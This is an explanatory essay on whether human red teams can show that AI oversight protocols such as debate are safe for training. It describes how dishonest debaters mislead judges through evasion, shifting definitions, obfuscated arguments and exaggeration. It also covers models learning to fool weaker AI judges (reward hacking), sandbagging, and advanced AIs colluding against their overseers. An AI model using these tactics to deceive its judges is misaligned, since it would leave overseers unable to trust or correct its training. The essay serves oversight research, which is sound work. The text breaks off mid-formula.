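# Can human red-teaming show that an oversight protocol is safe for training powerful AI?

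## What an oversight protocol is and what it means to break one

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which people, often with AI help, judge an AI system's outputs to produce the numerical reward used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give responses like those that scored well. In the simplest protocol, a person reads two answers and picks the better one, and developers already steer large language models this way. More elaborate protocols are meant for cases where the person can no longer tell which answer is better. Research on these protocols is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes scalable oversight as reliable supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

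Before training a powerful system on such a protocol, a developer can ask a human red team to try to break it by getting it to reward an answer or action that the team knows is bad. If the team succeeds, it is fairly clear that a system with at least their skill could do the same, and that training would push it to do so. Researchers disagree about what the developer learns, if anything, when the team fails.

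### When the judge cannot check the work

Suppose a firm hires a physicist to answer physics questions and sets the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used this case in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) to explain their research at OpenAI. They expected such a scheme to produce lazy and incorrect answers. This could happen without any bad intent, because a careful answer may take a week and a plausible one an hour, and the layperson can't tell them apart. The plausible answer may even look better, since it can leave out awkward qualifications. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if its reward came directly from human ratings.

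Small versions of the problem have already occurred. Barnes and colleagues cite an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because the human evaluator saw only a flat video clip, in which the behaviour looked right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured the effect on mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was the judge. A judge is the person or model whose verdict the protocol turns into reward. Reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, because the model was getting better at writing wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could see the fall because the problems had known answers, which they kept out of this training and used only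 to measure accuracy. In a field without known answers, nobody could have told when to stop training.

For oversight purposes, an AI adversary is any model that earns reward by misleading the protocol, whether or not it intends to.

### Debate, and how researchers test it

Debate is an attempt to get the judge some help from a second AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it out as a game with five steps, and illustrated it with a question about holidays:

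1. Both debaters receive a question, such as where to go on vacation.
2. Each states an answer. Alice picks Alaska and Bob picks Bali.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
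5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

One model usually plays both parts. Researchers differ on how to turn the verdict into a number. Kenton and colleagues set a solver against a critic and polled their AI judge eight times per debate. Each side's score was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver would give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. After training, the model can answer the question without a debate.

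The protocol depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard whether the claim holds in any given setting as an empirical question. A counting problem shows why they are hopeful. Suppose the question is how many primes there are in a range of a billion numbers, far too many for the judge to check. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it in the same way. After about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

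Irving and colleagues generalise the point with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can do only a manageable amount of work (polynomial time) can settle the problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check, by inspecting single answers. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if the judge watches a debate played perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that need only a manageable amount of memory, however long the computation runs, and nearly everyone believes it is much larger than NP.

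However, the proof assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and colleagues point out real debaters won't have. A dishonest debater can then make an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, so Bob can't point it out.

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed sandwiching, a way to test whether a protocol lifts judges above their own level. Experimenters choose a task at which a model can beat ordinary people but not experts. They give ordinary people the model and a protocol, and see whether those people can get expert-quality work out of the model without help from experts, who only check the work at the end. The gap between ordinary people and experts stands in for a future gap between people and machines. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code try to get a coding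 model to the standard that software engineers could have trained it to reach. Bowman and colleagues ran a relaxed version, with plain chat as the protocol and an answer key in place of the experts. Their participants, working with an unreliable assistant, beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. But nobody had trained the assistant to win the participants over, so the result measures how much the chat helped them and is only weak evidence of how the protocol would hold up under attack.

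### What "safe for training" means

A protocol is safe for training a particular system if, for every strategy that system could find, honest play earns more than dishonest play. "Dishonest" here covers any strategy with a bad result. Write $h$ for honest play, $D$ for the set of dishonest strategies within the system's reach, and $R$ for the average reward a strategy earns. The condition is

$$R(h) > R(d) \quad \text{for every } d \in D.$$

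In debate, strategies compete head to head. Barnes and colleagues require that the judge prefer honesty to each dishonest strategy more than half the time, and they conclude that the best play is honest. This follows if the rules treat both sides alike. A liar who faces an honest opponent wins less than half the time, and could win half by becoming honest too. If two liars meet, at least one of them wins no more than half the time, and that one would do better by switching to honesty. So no pairing that includes a liar is stable. Breaking a protocol means finding a strategy that it reliably rewards even though the result is bad, and a single such strategy violates the condition.

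High average accuracy is a much weaker property. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the point with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks whatever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly tell the truth. On a sample of grade-school mathematics, the model they tried chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on accuracy while providing no oversight whatsoever. What they propose to measure instead is the advantage of truth over falsehood,

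$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the judge gives to an agent's answer when the agent argues for the true one and when it argues for the false one. Suppose an agent arguing for the truth gets a probability of 0.8 from the judge, and one arguing for the falsehood still gets 0.6. The difference is then about 0.29. For OpenTrust it is zero. This is closer to the right quantity, but it is still an average over the lies that somebody thought to have a model tell, and the condition above covers every lie the trained system could come up with.

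Kenton and colleagues encountered an unplanned break in early debate experiments, when they let the critic write as much as it liked. The judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic's grew longer and it soon won on almost all prompts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also cut off explanations that might have helped the judge. With the limits in place, debate peaked at about 75% accuracy, against 73% for the judge alone, and stayed near its peak through many more training steps. This result favours debate, but the original protocol broke soon after training began and its designers had to patch it.

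Even a protocol that met the condition would not guarantee a safe finished model. The condition concerns which strategy earns the most reward, and training might never reach that strategy. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge might reward complete honesty over lying without rewarding a small lie over a big one, so training could not move the model toward honesty in small steps. Honesty may also not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can play honestly, within the rules of the task, and still disclose information through the transcript that they should have withheld.

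Computer security is also separate from the oversight protocol, because a model that never escapes can still fool its judge and learn the wrong lesson. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, September 2026) summarises OpenAI guidelines on reinforcement learning that list alignment training, containment and monitoring as three different pillars. OpenAI also red-teams its containment. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the sealed environment where research runs.

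Attacking a protocol is easy to confuse with another activity called red-teaming, probably the most familiar one, which is searching for inputs that make a model fail. An example is a cleverly worded prompt that gets a chatbot to explain something it should refuse to explain. In that kind of red-teaming, the model stays fixed and the attacker varies its inputs. Someone attacking a protocol holds the judging procedure fixed and varies the behaviour being judged, looking for bad answers or actions that score well. A bad prompt does its damage when somebody types it, whereas a flaw in the protocol does damage during training, because training repeatedly rewards the model for exploiting the flaw.

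### How far such protocols are in use

As far as the public record shows, such scalable oversight protocols are hardly used outside research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reported in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production. Laboratories don't publish everything they do, so some may use them without documenting it publicly. If laboratories aren't using them, it wouldn't be for lack of interest. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, presented debate between AIs under a human moderator as the primary agenda of his scalable oversight work, citing research at Anthropic.

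Other recent papers are theoretical or experimental. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) rates the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little validation at scale. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a new protocol with proofs about its performance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges, but weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gains in most settings, which matters if developers hope to spend less on human judges. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) argues that the theory has neglected learning, because an AI that seems to solve very hard problems has probably learned something about which instances tend to occur in the world. Without a documented record of use, a developer who wants to know whether a protocol is safe for training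 has to rely on tests made beforehand.

### The inference from failed attacks

Written out, the argument from a failed red team to a safe protocol has three premises.

1. Capable people tried to break the protocol and failed.
2. If there had been a flaw, they would have found it.
3. What they cannot find, the AI to be trained on the protocol cannot find either.

Therefore the protocol is safe for training that AI.

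The claim that people would have found any flaw is best read as saying that they would have found any flaw within human reach, given their numbers, time and motivation. Read literally, it would make the claim about the AI redundant, since there would be no flaw left for anyone to find, and few people who have debugged a program would believe it. Money can help people find more of the flaws within their reach. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020), Barnes recruited people to play the dishonest side and planned to bring in more or offer prizes if the first few found nothing wrong with the mechanism.

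But we still have to infer whether the AI could break the protocol from whether human testers could. This is hard because of the capability gap, which is the difference in relevant skill between the people who tested the protocol and the AI to be trained on it. Paying the testers more doesn't obviously help with that inference.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the AI will train against the same system the red team attacked. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for judging every debate, and suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of them. A red team that argued only before human judges has not tested that model.

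Researchers disagree about these premises. Some think human attackers provide a fair test, and they accept all three premises, at least as a working assumption, once a protocol has withstood enough skilled and devious attackers. Others think human failure is weak evidence about a trained AI. They grant that the people tried hard but deny that the AI's search will stop where theirs did. A third group would have the model that is due for training attack its own overseers. This removes the need to infer anything from people to machines, but the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. A fourth view is that no failed attack establishes any of the premises by itself, and that it only supports them as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting.

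## The view that human adversaries are a fair trial

People who trust human red teams base their case on the gap between the debater and the judge, so they don't have to believe that a person can argue as well as a superhuman AI. In the earlier example, the physicist knows far more than the layperson who sets the pay, much as a future AI may know far more than the physicist. If a set of rules makes honesty the physicist's best way to get paid, the same rules might make honesty the AI's best way to get reward from the physicist. If the physicist can fool the layperson under those rules, there is little reason to expect them to stop the AI from fooling the physicist.

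Barnes and colleagues wrote that success with human experts would give them a mechanism for training superhuman systems. They would take failure as a warning that human evaluators may not be able to tell whether such a system's behaviour is correct, helpful or safe.

### Putting people in the machines' place

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was the first full statement of this view. Language models couldn't yet hold a serious debate, and Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, didn't want to wait until the models could. They proposed replacing both AI debaters with people and keeping the human judge. This resembles what researchers in human-computer interaction call a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that here everyone would know the debaters were people.

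One attraction of testing with human adversaries is that the judge is human, as in the final system. AI methods will change before the protocol is needed, but the person reading the debate will have the same biases and limited patience. Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. With the debaters' help, a judge who can follow an argument may reach answers they couldn't reach alone, but debaters will learn to exploit a judge with strong biases. Irving and Askell guessed that there was a threshold of ability between these two cases, and they didn't know which side of it people fall on.

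Irving and Askell asked whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because most people are out of practice at sustained lying. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters to practise against each other, and wanted to keep the ones who won most. They admitted that this would still leave doubt about whether a better strategy existed. They worried especially about experts, since someone who knows a field well may be skilled only at telling the truth about it, while an AI trained to win might also be skilled at lying about it.

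Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal debates. In one game, two players look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One tells the truth about it and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles to show where they claim a feature is, such as an ear, and at the end each reveals a single pixel, which is the only evidence that can't be a lie. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. But they noticed that a judge could get the same result by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because human liars struggle to invent details that fast. An AI might do it easily. A protocol can therefore pass a trial with human debaters for a reason that no longer holds when the debaters are AIs.

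Another debate, on a question in theoretical computer science, failed in a more useful way. A layperson who watched the whole debate picked the dishonest debater because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. For the next debate, which was about quantum computers, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge who read it picked the honest side. The researchers acknowledged that this is very little data, but it shows the method on a small scale, since people found a fault in the rules and the researchers changed them.

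### The OpenAI programme

Barnes and colleagues turned the proposal into a research programme in the second half of 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One problem is to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air pocket melts. The team wanted questions that debaters could reliably get right but smart, attentive judges often got wrong. They had also tried tasks in which the debaters could read a text and the judge saw only limited quotations. They preferred physics partly because its concepts confuse the judge, and a useful protocol would have to cope with that confusion.

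The team wanted debaters who could explain their answers. A question about slinkies was difficult because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. They didn't expect or require debate to handle knowledge of that kind.

The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They had first tried a more conventional experiment, showing free-form debates to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They planned to compare the workers' verdicts with how well people did before reading anything, or after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong, but the workers rushed. The team then switched to very smart and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still weren't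 reliable. They concluded that honesty needed a clear, systematic advantage, large enough to see without a statistical comparison. That seems sensible, since a small advantage might disappear against the better liars the protocol has to face later.

They worked in a loop:

1. Run debates and see whether the judges get the right answer.
2. If they do so reliably, try harder to break the protocol, with more debates, harder questions, red teams from inside and outside the group, or a bounty.
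3. If they don't, find out why, and state the problem precisely.
4. Design a rule that removes the problem, make it practical for human debaters, and start again.

### How the dishonest debaters cheated

In free-form debates, the dishonest side did well by avoiding definite answers. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, and responded with another question. Judges soon lost track of which objections either side had answered.

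Barnes and colleagues responded with structured rounds. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, using at most 250 characters for the whole argument, and then objects to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the dispute is narrow enough for a layperson to judge. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round. Bob narrowed the prime-counting debate in the same way, by repeatedly pointing to the bad half of Alice's count, but here the debaters have to use ordinary language.

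The next problem was the ambiguity of ordinary language. One example is the argument that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that total doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. Structured rounds had made this easier, because the judge now looked mainly at one small piece of the argument.

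The repair was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the experimenters can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the dispute. If several copies give the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false on that meaning. If their answers differ, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends what a perfectly played debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

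Barnes and colleagues could not save a copy of a human debater, so they needed substitutes. One rule brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Under another, the debaters went back to an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the opponent, and replayed the debate from there. This second rule requires good faith from someone whose job is to deceive, but Barnes and colleagues considered that acceptable because they were imitating something machines would do automatically. Human testers therefore attacked a rough imitation of the rule an AI would face, and an AI might find weaknesses in the real rule that never came up in these tests.

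The researchers also made several smaller repairs. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who makes only true claims that add up to a false impression. They let the honest debater challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion. Debaters could also waste time by repeatedly steering back to the same question, so the researchers deducted a small part of the score for choosing where the argument goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will find it and recover the lost points, while a dishonest debater facing an honest argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

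Exaggeration needed some mathematics. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever was closer once the truth is known, exaggeration wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily. With a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what turns out to be true, the two debaters can expect

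$$0.98\ln 0.98 + 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx -0.098$$

and

$$0.98\ln 0.9999 + 0.02\ln 0.0001 \approx -0.184.$$

The honest debater's expected score is higher, so exaggeration no longer pays.

These results are decent evidence for the fair-trial view. People found real faults, and most involved judges and language, which won't go away when AI debaters arrive. The results are also a reason for caution about any protocol that people haven't yet broken, because several sets of rules looked reasonable until somebody found a new way to cheat.

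In August 2020 Barnes tried to recruit better dishonest debaters. She wanted volunteers who could follow the physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception", and believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win. They would play against trained honest debaters before screened judges, who had five minutes for the final round. OpenAI offered the honest debaters $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more, and offered the dishonest debaters no pay at that stage. This was a reasonable way to test whether practised honest debaters could win, but Irving and Askell had been worried about practised liars, and most of the training here went to the honest side.

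### The problem with no repair

The *Debate update* of that December was mainly about a problem that the researchers could not fix. Barnes had run into an example while playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was sure that they would if there were no friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument that seemed to prove the opposite, using the Bernoulli principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

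This was an obfuscated argument. The prime-counting debate shows how badly such an argument can undermine the protocol. Bob beats Alice in that debate because he always knows which half of her count is wrong. Suppose instead that he knows only that the total is wrong and that there is a single error somewhere in a range of a billion numbers. He then has to guess at every split, and his chance of guessing right thirty times in a row is $1/2^{30}$, or about one in a billion. In almost every such debate, the judge will end up checking a number that Alice has counted correctly.

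Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but showing that they exist is much easier, because quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors. The question for debate is whether any smaller prime divides RSA-2048.

The honest debater says yes, reports the result of such a test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, and claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but can't reliably say which one without being able to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can therefore only say that there is a mistake somewhere in the argument, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

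The judge then faces two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's argument contains a mistake but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly correct if it comes from the dishonest one. To tell the arguments apart, the judge has to be very lucky or check nearly every step, and a judge who can check every step doesn't need a debate.

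Changing the burden of proof doesn't help much. If an argument stands unless the opponent finds the flaw, the liar wins with an obfuscated one. If the opponent only has to claim there is a flaw somewhere, the liar can bring down any long honest argument. To defend it, the honest debater would have to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found by now. That may be possible for RSA-2048, since finding a mistake in the proof should be much easier than finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular example would cause problems in a real debate.

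Barnes and Christiano were more worried about physics. An expert who has worked on many similar problems may feel that an argument takes the wrong approach, and a layperson cannot check that feeling. Honest arguments also tend to get long once the expert has to spell out every shortcut. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had reached around 30 questions with less than half of the argument covered. By that point the debaters' disagreements were very small, at most about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

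They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They thought many important decisions can't be justified this way. They had no fix, but in 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol meant to reduce the problem.

Barnes told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown this result by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and thought that a debater with practice could become good at producing them. She said they hadn't established it in a way that other people should necessarily believe, though she was pessimistic herself. Irving and others had raised the general worry years before, pointing out that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. The human debates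 added the finding that an ordinary physics question can be enough to cause the problem, without any cryptography. This is probably the best result that human red-teaming of debate has produced so far.

### Later experiments with human judges

Most later researchers asked the narrower question of whether debate helps a human judge at all. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an early study by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text they couldn't fully read.

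A 2023 experiment, which Michael (2024) describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, did better. Judges answered questions about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading them. The debaters had read the stories and could show the judge verified quotations. To get good debaters, Michael and his colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team, who had practice defending whichever side they were assigned.

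The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human ratings. Judges did significantly better with debate, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters and again found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. They also found that as debaters got better at winning, the judge got better at finding the truth. People who think human adversaries are a fair trial would probably welcome this trend most, because it suggests that extra skill helps the honest side more.

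But the judges' handicap in these experiments was that they hadn't read the story. They could understand it, and a good quotation could settle the question. Barnes and colleagues moved away from a similar kind of task in favour of confusing physics. Michael mentions that researchers at DeepMind got no positive results for debate on tasks with no hidden text. Their judges were weaker language models, so human judges might have done better.

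Two newer studies used claims that ordinary people find hard to assess. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true in 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy, in which GPT-4o did the arguing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports 507 human verdicts from five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each person judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns a side and up to 100 words a turn. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

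| Study | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

An opponent makes it harder to mislead people. In the COVID-19 study, among judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer, 39.5% kept it after hearing only a consultant who argued for the wrong answer, compared with about 87% when both sides argued. Groups of judges can also do better than single judges. In the 2026 experiments, combining people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also say that the benefit of a debate carried over to related questions, with a rise from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their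 statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of a real effect.

None of these figures is near 90%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Barnes and colleagues screened their judges and used much more elaborate rules. A bigger reservation for training is that the debaters weren't very dangerous. The 2026 researchers gave Claude instructions but didn't train it further to win. They also had to require each debater to keep to a consistent position, because models that tend to be truthful might otherwise have drifted into agreement. Irving and Askell had worried about people who lie badly, and the same problem arises with these models.

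### What accuracy leaves out

All of these experiments measure average accuracy on questions with known answers, because researchers can't score a verdict without knowing the truth. The protocol, however, is for questions where nobody knows the answer. Irving and Askell remarked that if there were another source of truth, developers would train on it directly.

The average is a problem even where the answers are known. Suppose the honest side wins 70% of debates overall, but this is made up of 90% on three quarters of the questions and 10% on the remaining quarter. Take a model that tells the truth on the three quarters and lies on the rest. Against an always honest opponent it wins half the time where both are honest and 90% of the time where it lies, so its overall rate is

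$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.9 = 0.6.$$

This selective liar gets more reward than the honest model, so the protocol isn't safe for training, even though its judges are right 70% of the time. The numbers are invented, but a single accuracy figure can't rule out a case like this. A human red team could look for the bad quarter on purpose, as red teams are meant to, but most of the later experiments didn't ask anyone to do so.

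Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object instead that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. A consultant in these experiments has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. When debate beats consultancy, this shows only that people do better if they always hear both sides than if they sometimes hear only the wrong one, which is not very surprising. An AI in training would choose what to argue for and would learn to choose whatever scores well, so the measure should be how much better it scores by arguing for the truth. They propose measuring this with the agent score difference, which is the difference in log probabilities set out earlier.

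The objection matters less for debate itself. If two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is the agent under test, so the agent score difference and the judge's accuracy are equivalent. Michael's and Khan's findings about debate can therefore stand, and the doubt is about what they compared it with.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with a small language model as the judge. They used a version of the score in which 2 is perfect and 0 means that truth has no advantage. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, the judge with no help scored 1.24, and the various forms of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Consultancy was therefore much worse than leaving the judge alone, and debate was a little better. If human judges behave similarly, then consultancy was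 an easy baseline for debate to beat in the studies with human judges, but one small test with an AI judge is not enough to assume that they do.

The measure has the same weakness as the human trials, because it can only score lies that a model tells on request. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. For future work, they suggest looking at the worst scores instead of the average to catch rare and catastrophic failures, which would be closer to what safety for training requires.

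### Why a break counts for more than survival

Write $D_{\text{human}}$ for the dishonest strategies that human testers can find and $D_{\text{AI}}$ for those that the trained model can find. If the model is at least as skilled as the testers, then

$$D_{\text{human}} \subseteq D_{\text{AI}}.$$

So the AI can also use any break that people find. When people find nothing, they learn something about $D_{\text{human}}$ but nothing directly about the rest of $D_{\text{AI}}$. Irving and Askell expected this. They thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because alignment gets harder as systems get more advanced. They worried most that an experiment would lead people to approve a scheme that doesn't work. They hoped relative results would carry over to AI better. Even if 90% accuracy with people doesn't carry over, one form of debate might still be more reliable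 than another.

A break isn't always conclusive either, because the honest debater in these trials is also human. Perhaps Barnes couldn't find the flaw in the Bernoulli argument because she didn't know enough about fluids, and a more capable AI would have found it at once. But the dishonest debater would be just as capable and could presumably make arguments whose flaws are harder to find, so it's unclear which side would gain. Tricks that work on the judge, like evasion and shifting definitions, seem much more likely to carry over to debates between AIs, since the judge would still be human.

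In the podcast interview, Filan said that AI can surely break any protocol that people can, and asked Barnes how anyone would know that surviving human attacks is enough for training powerful systems. Barnes said this was obviously very hard, and that she didn't expect to be able to give strong assurance. She hoped to do a bit better than reporting that people had tried and failed, by finding principled arguments that certain rules exclude whole classes of strategy. Even then, she expected the assurance to be closer to "we can't do any better" than to a reason for trust. Debate had appealed to her because she thought that if evenly matched debaters can't give truth even a slight advantage, it's hard to see what could.

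Barnes and colleagues had already expressed the same reservation in a footnote to the sentence describing success. They wrote that if they found a form of debate that worked on the hardest questions against the most devious liars they could recruit, they would be pleased but might well still be uncertain whether it would work with superhuman debaters. Becoming confident that it was robust to more than human debating skill "seems like a very hard problem".

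## The view that human failure says little about a trained AI

Barnes and colleagues doubted that they could infer much about superhuman liars from a protocol's success against human ones. Other researchers think we can infer very little, however clever and well paid the human liars were. They have three reasons. A more capable adversary may use strategies that its testers can't foresee. Training searches for whatever the judge rewards, so it can find a misleading strategy without the model intending to deceive anyone. And a system may behave well until a failure would be very harmful, which could leave no chance to try again.

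Someone could accept one of these reasons and reject the others. The worry about foresight applies only if the AI is smarter than its testers in some way that matters. The worry about search applies to any AI trained extensively against a judge with exploitable habits, and researchers can already study it in small models.

### Strategies that testers can't foresee

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. Several concern oversight. He argues that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't", so people can't mentally check all its options beforehand. He also argues that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes. A model that learns to predict ratings accurately has to learn these mistakes too, and a model that then maximises ratings will exploit the mistakes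 that raise them most.

Knowing what an adversary wants isn't enough to predict its moves. The article *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Deep Blue played better than its programmers, so they couldn't predict its moves, even though they knew it would try to win.

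The article adds a thought experiment in which you give a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second machine picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You expect the same thing from both machines on any single turn, but over a whole game you expect Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, you should suspect that it is better than it looks. A red team's list of known tricks is a bit like those probabilities. It may be a reasonable summary of what a liar would try, but someone relying on it could still badly underestimate how often a very good liar would succeed.

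The strategies covered so far are ones that testers fail to think of but might recognise if someone showed them. *Strong uncontainability* describes strategies that testers wouldn't expect to work even if they saw them. Someone in the 10th century could suggest cooling a house by diverting a stream through the living room, but not by air conditioning. Even with an air conditioner's exact blueprint, they wouldn't expect it to work, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that they don't know about. More time and money might help a red team find the tricks it overlooked, but it would still fail to recognise a strategy of this kind.

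Whether such strategies exist depends on the domain. The article contrasts chemistry with human psychology. Chemists know the rules well enough to be confident that no one, however clever, could turn lead into gold with a reagent. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising. Such strategies are therefore a concern for oversight protocols, where the target is usually a human judge.

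Debate has an answer to this objection that ordinary human rating lacks, because the testers don't need to foresee the liar's move if the opponent, a copy of the same model, can see through it and explain it to the judge. Obfuscated arguments are one exception, because the opponent can't find the flaw either. Yudkowsky expects another, because he thinks sufficiently advanced AIs could reason about each other's code and cooperate against the people who set them up as rivals. Human debaters can't reason about each other in this way, so a human red team can't test for it.

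It's hard to say how much smarter than the red team an AI must be before this argument applies, and the argument provides no way to find out. Nobody disputes the gap in the Deep Blue and air conditioner examples, but a model slightly better than the red team might have only slightly better tricks.

### Training as a search

A model in training can learn to mislead the judge without out-thinking anyone. If the judge gives high scores to a misleading kind of output, each update makes that kind more common.

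Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misleads the judge in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, and that each update multiplies the odds of the misleading strategy by $e^{0.01}$, an increase of about 1%. The odds are the ratio of misleading outputs to all the others, so they start at 1 to 9,999. After $t$ updates, the share $p_t$ of misleading outputs satisfies

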